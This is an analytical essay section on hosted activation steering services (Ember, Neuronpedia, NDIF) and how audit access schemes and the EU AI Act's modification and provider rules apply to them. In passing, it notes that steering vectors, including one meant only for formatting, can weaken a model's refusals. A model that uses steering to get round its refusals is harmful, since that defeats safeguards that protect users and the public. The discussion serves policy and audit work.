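Other access categories come from research on auditing, in which outsiders test an AI system for its developer, a regulator or the public. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send queries and observe the outputs. White-box access includes the weights, activations and gradients, and lets an auditor attack the model more strongly, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it. Grey-box access is partial access between the two. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as its code, data and internal test results.

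Hosted steering is a form of grey-box access. It gives the user more than black-box access because they can change activations, but less than white-box access because they cannot read the weights and usually cannot get gradients. The grey-box label covers very different services. One might let customers turn up ten features but return only text, so they see no more than an ordinary chat user. Another might let customers read activations but not change them, so they see far more but have no new way to alter the model's behaviour.

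*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks access by how close it brings an auditor to reproducing the system from scratch, leaving aside limits on resources. Steering would rank low because turning up a pirate feature, for example, reveals almost nothing about how to rebuild the model. But a user doesn't need to rebuild a model to weaken its refusals, so a low rank is not evidence that steering is safe.

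The two papers also use "white-box" differently. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the term covers the training procedure and source code as well as the weights, while Casper and colleagues exclude methodology and code. A contract or law that granted white-box access would need to list exactly what that access included.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors should have at least black-box access. One of its reasons is that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee fails if customers can steer the model but auditors can't, because auditors would miss cases where steering weakens the model's refusals.

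An auditor should therefore be able to change at least as much as customers can. Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors state what access and methods they used, because readers need this information to interpret the results properly. For a model with a steering service, the statement should list the features, layers and strengths the auditor tested.

Auditors may also want more steering access than customers have, so they can look for harmful behaviour that ordinary prompts fail to bring out. Such a finding would matter most if the host planned to offer steering to customers, because text alone might not produce the same behaviour.

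### Release levels

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged access to generative AI systems in six levels:

- fully closed;
- gradual or staged access;
- hosted access;
- cloud-based or API access;
- downloadable access;
- fully open.

None of these levels is specific to steering. Ember falls under cloud-based or API access, as do prompt-only APIs and fine-tuning APIs, so the gradient cannot show whether steering is closer to prompting or to fine-tuning. It is more useful for classifying the underlying models, since it separates Ember's downloadable Llama models from Claude.

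*Beyond Release* (2025) argues that who can use something a developer releases also depends on whether they have suitable resources and skills. The paper therefore analyses access along the three axes of resourcing, usability and utility. Ember, for example, made Llama much easier to steer without changing the model's release status.

A regulator that looked only at release decisions would miss this kind of change. *Beyond Release* notes that making a system more accessible affects both who can use it and what resources people need to manage its risks. But its axes of access measure how easily people can use a system, not how deeply they can alter it.

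### Where does the change happen?

*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) presents a software toolkit from IBM that does give activation steering its own category. The toolkit sorts steering methods by what they change. The paper uses "steering" for any lightweight, deliberate control of a model's behaviour, including prompting and fine-tuning. The table gives the four categories in slightly simplified notation, where x is the prompt, θ is the model's weights and p is the model's output probabilities.

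| Category | What changes | Notation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input control | The prompt, through a function σ that rewrites it | p(σ(x); θ) | Adding an instruction |
| Structural control | The weights or architecture, from θ to θ′ | p(x; θ′) | Fine-tuning, including LoRA |
| State control | The activations or attention weights, through code h that acts as the model runs | p(x; θ, h) | Adding a steering vector |
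| Output control | The choice of tokens, through a procedure d | d(p(x; θ)) | Logit bias |

Miehling and colleagues list Neuronpedia's steering feature and vLLM-Hook among existing tools for state control. They describe state control as "ephemeral" because it happens only while the model is running. Of the schemes discussed here, theirs comes closest to ranking what a user can change, although it does not order its four categories by power or risk.

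The categories would be hard to use as legal boundaries, because a fixed steering vector changes from state control to structural control if a developer stores it as a bias. A hosted LoRA can also be temporary, so being temporary doesn't distinguish state control from it.

A user can combine categories. A typical request to a steering service includes a prompt, some feature settings and sampling controls, so it uses three of the four. Miehling and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 1.5B with both PASTA, a state control that increases the model's attention to chosen parts of the prompt, and DeAL, an output control that looks ahead at possible continuations before choosing one. The combination balanced truthfulness and informativeness better than either control did alone.

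The toolkit also breaks an activation steering method into four components, which may be more useful for writing access rules. The estimator computes the direction, the selector sets where to apply it, the transform defines the edit, and the gate determines at each step whether to make it. The table shows who controls each component in four of the services described earlier.

| Service | Direction | Layer | Edit | Timing |
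|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ember | Host computes, user selects | Host | User sets the strength | User can add conditions |
| Neuronpedia | Host computes, user selects | User selects from those on offer | User sets the strength | Not stated |
| Ramp's Steer | Host computes from the user's words | Host | User selects one of three settings | Not stated |
| NDIF | User | User | User | User |

All four services offer state control, so a rule that covered the whole category equally would overlook most of the differences between them.

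### When does a modified model get a new provider?

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also evaluate those models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

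If another company then modifies the model, the Act allows for that company to become the provider of the modified version, but does not specify when. The European Commission takes the view in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that the company becomes a provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

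The Commission measures computation in floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. If the modifying company cannot find out or estimate the original amount, it uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

The guidelines' section on modification gives fine-tuning as an example but does not mention steering, so it is unclear whether steering counts as modification. A host could argue that it does not, because the weights are the same before and after each request. A regulator could reply that a model with a saved steering setting behaves exactly like one with an altered bias, and that altering a bias modifies the model.

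The Commission's rules for counting computation favour the host. For a model without systemic risk, only computation "directly contributing to parameter updates" counts, and the parameters are the model's weights and biases. Computing a difference vector updates none of them, so arguably none of that computation counts. The annex mentions activations only to exclude the computation used to recompute them during training to save memory.

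Under the guidelines, the Commission also decides case by case who has made a modification. It says that control over the weights may be an important factor, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API. In hosted steering the host always controls the weights, which suggests that the host, not the customer, would be responsible. For Ember, that would have meant Goodfire, which was running models that Meta had developed.

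A developer that offers steering on its own model is in a simpler position because it is already the provider. The Commission treats any later development by the provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must keep assessing and reducing that risk throughout the lifecycle. A developer that added steering to such a model would therefore probably have to include the steering in its risk assessment, however little computation it took.

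### How far below the threshold is steering?

The European Commission gives a formula for estimating the training computation of many large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, C is 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Because C is below 10²⁵, the Act does not presume that this model has systemic risk.

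Suppose a user makes a difference vector by running 1,000 texts of 500 tokens each through the model. Running a model forwards takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A full training step takes about six, because it also works backwards through the model to compute gradients. The table compares making this vector with fine-tuning on the same texts and with training an SAE with 65,536 features on 8 billion activations.

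| Change | Calculation | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference vector | 2 × 70 billion × 500,000 | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 1/30,000,000 |
| Full fine-tuning, one pass through the texts | 6 × 70 billion × 500,000 | 2.1 × 10¹⁷ | 1/10,000,000 |
| SAE, including recording the activations | 2 × 70 billion × 8 billion + 6 × 1.07 billion × 8 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 1/1,800 |

The SAE figure is a high estimate, because the host can stop each run at the layer it is recording. It is also doubtful that the computation counts at all, since training an SAE does not update the original model. Even if it does count, the SAE would use less than 4% of the lower fixed threshold, which is a third of 10²³.

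Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model would reach the threshold only if it used 5 trillion tokens, which is a third of the original training data, or 10 billion texts of 500 tokens each. The criterion therefore excludes nearly all fine-tuning as well as nearly all steering, so a host cannot cite it as evidence that the Commission considers steering less serious than fine-tuning.

The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it calls primarily forward-looking. Its summary page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, presents the criterion as a practical way to spare people who make only minor changes.

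### What does a compute test miss?

The European Commission justifies the threshold by saying it expects a modification of this size to change the model significantly. This is a good reason to regulate very large modifications, but it does not show that small ones are harmless. Morris and colleagues greatly improved a model's mathematics scores by training only 13 numbers, and Xiong and colleagues weakened a model's refusals with a vector meant only to format its answers.

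These changes may not be significant in the Commission's sense. Most of the mathematical skill was probably already in the model, and weaker refusals in a 7-billion-weight model are unlikely to create systemic risk. But the results show that the amount of compute a change takes is a poor guide to its effect. A similar loss of refusals in a far more capable model could matter much more and would still be far below the compute threshold.

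Compute is a practical measure because a company can estimate it from a few numbers, while measuring a change in capabilities or risk takes a set of tests and some agreement on what counts as significant. If the Commission set a very low compute threshold, thousands of customers with saved steering settings could become providers. Their duties would cover only the modification, so the documentation might be no more than a list of features and strengths. But a customer who modified a model with systemic risk would also have to notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk.

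The threshold is only indicative, and the Commission says it will always need to assess individual cases. It could therefore decide that a modification that used little compute had significantly changed a model. The guidelines give modifiers little help predicting when this would happen. They are also not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

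### Changes to high-risk systems

The AI Act has a separate test for AI systems, the products that companies build from models. It classes some systems, such as software that screens job applicants, as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must show, in a procedure called a conformity assessment, that the systems meet requirements such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

A change to a high-risk system after its release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone else who makes such a change becomes the system's provider, as long as the system remains high-risk. Anyone who makes an AI system high-risk by changing its intended purpose also becomes its provider.

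This test depends on what a change does, so it could cover steering that uses almost no computation. Suppose an employer buys a screening system and turns up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness", hoping to make the system fairer. In Anthropic's tests, turning up a feature with this label increased age bias. If a similar side effect caused the screening system to stop meeting the requirements, and its provider had not planned for the change, the employer could become the new provider by changing one number. A prompt or fine-tune with the same effect would be treated the same way.

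The employer might not know that this had happened. Any test based on effects has this weakness, because the person making the change has to measure the effects or rely on someone who has.

The original provider could reduce the uncertainty by including steering in its conformity assessment. It might test five features at three strengths each and let customers use any one of the 15 resulting settings. Because the provider would have planned for these changes, a customer who chose one would not be making a substantial modification. This approach would not work for a free-vector interface, because the provider cannot test every vector in advance.

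### What changed in 2026?

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act from 27 July 2026. It did not change the definition of substantial modification or the conditions for becoming a new provider, but it postponed most high-risk duties, including those in Article 25, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The employer in the example above would therefore not yet take on a provider's duties. Providers' duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

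The amendments will require a system's original provider to give more help to a new provider that takes over responsibility for it: technical documentation, an explanation of known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing. For a system with steering controls, that access would be of limited use unless the new provider could run the system both with and without steering. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

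Companies that supply models, tools or services for a high-risk system will also have to agree in writing what information and technical access they will provide. A steering host could be one of these suppliers. For instance, if a recruitment company built its product on a steered variant, the agreement could require the host to give notice before changing a feature or replacing its SAE. Companies that break either of these rules can face fines.

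The amendments also strengthen regulators' access. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, now also supervises many AI systems built by the same company that developed the underlying model. It can order those companies to provide access to the systems and explain them. The provision does not specify whether access includes activations or steering controls, so the AI Office may have to decide case by case.

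From 2 December 2026, a new prohibition covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers may not offer a system designed for this purpose. If a system's design or "user-facing functionalities" make such output foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, providers also may not offer it without adequate safeguards.

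This wording could affect hosts that offer steering on image models, as Goodfire did with Paint With Ember. A control that turns a feature up or down is a user-facing function that takes no technical skill to use. A host that left a relevant feature in its catalogue without other safeguards would therefore struggle to argue that the user had significantly modified the system. A host with a free-vector interface would have a stronger argument if the user had to train a vector elsewhere and upload it, although the host would still have chosen to accept uploads.
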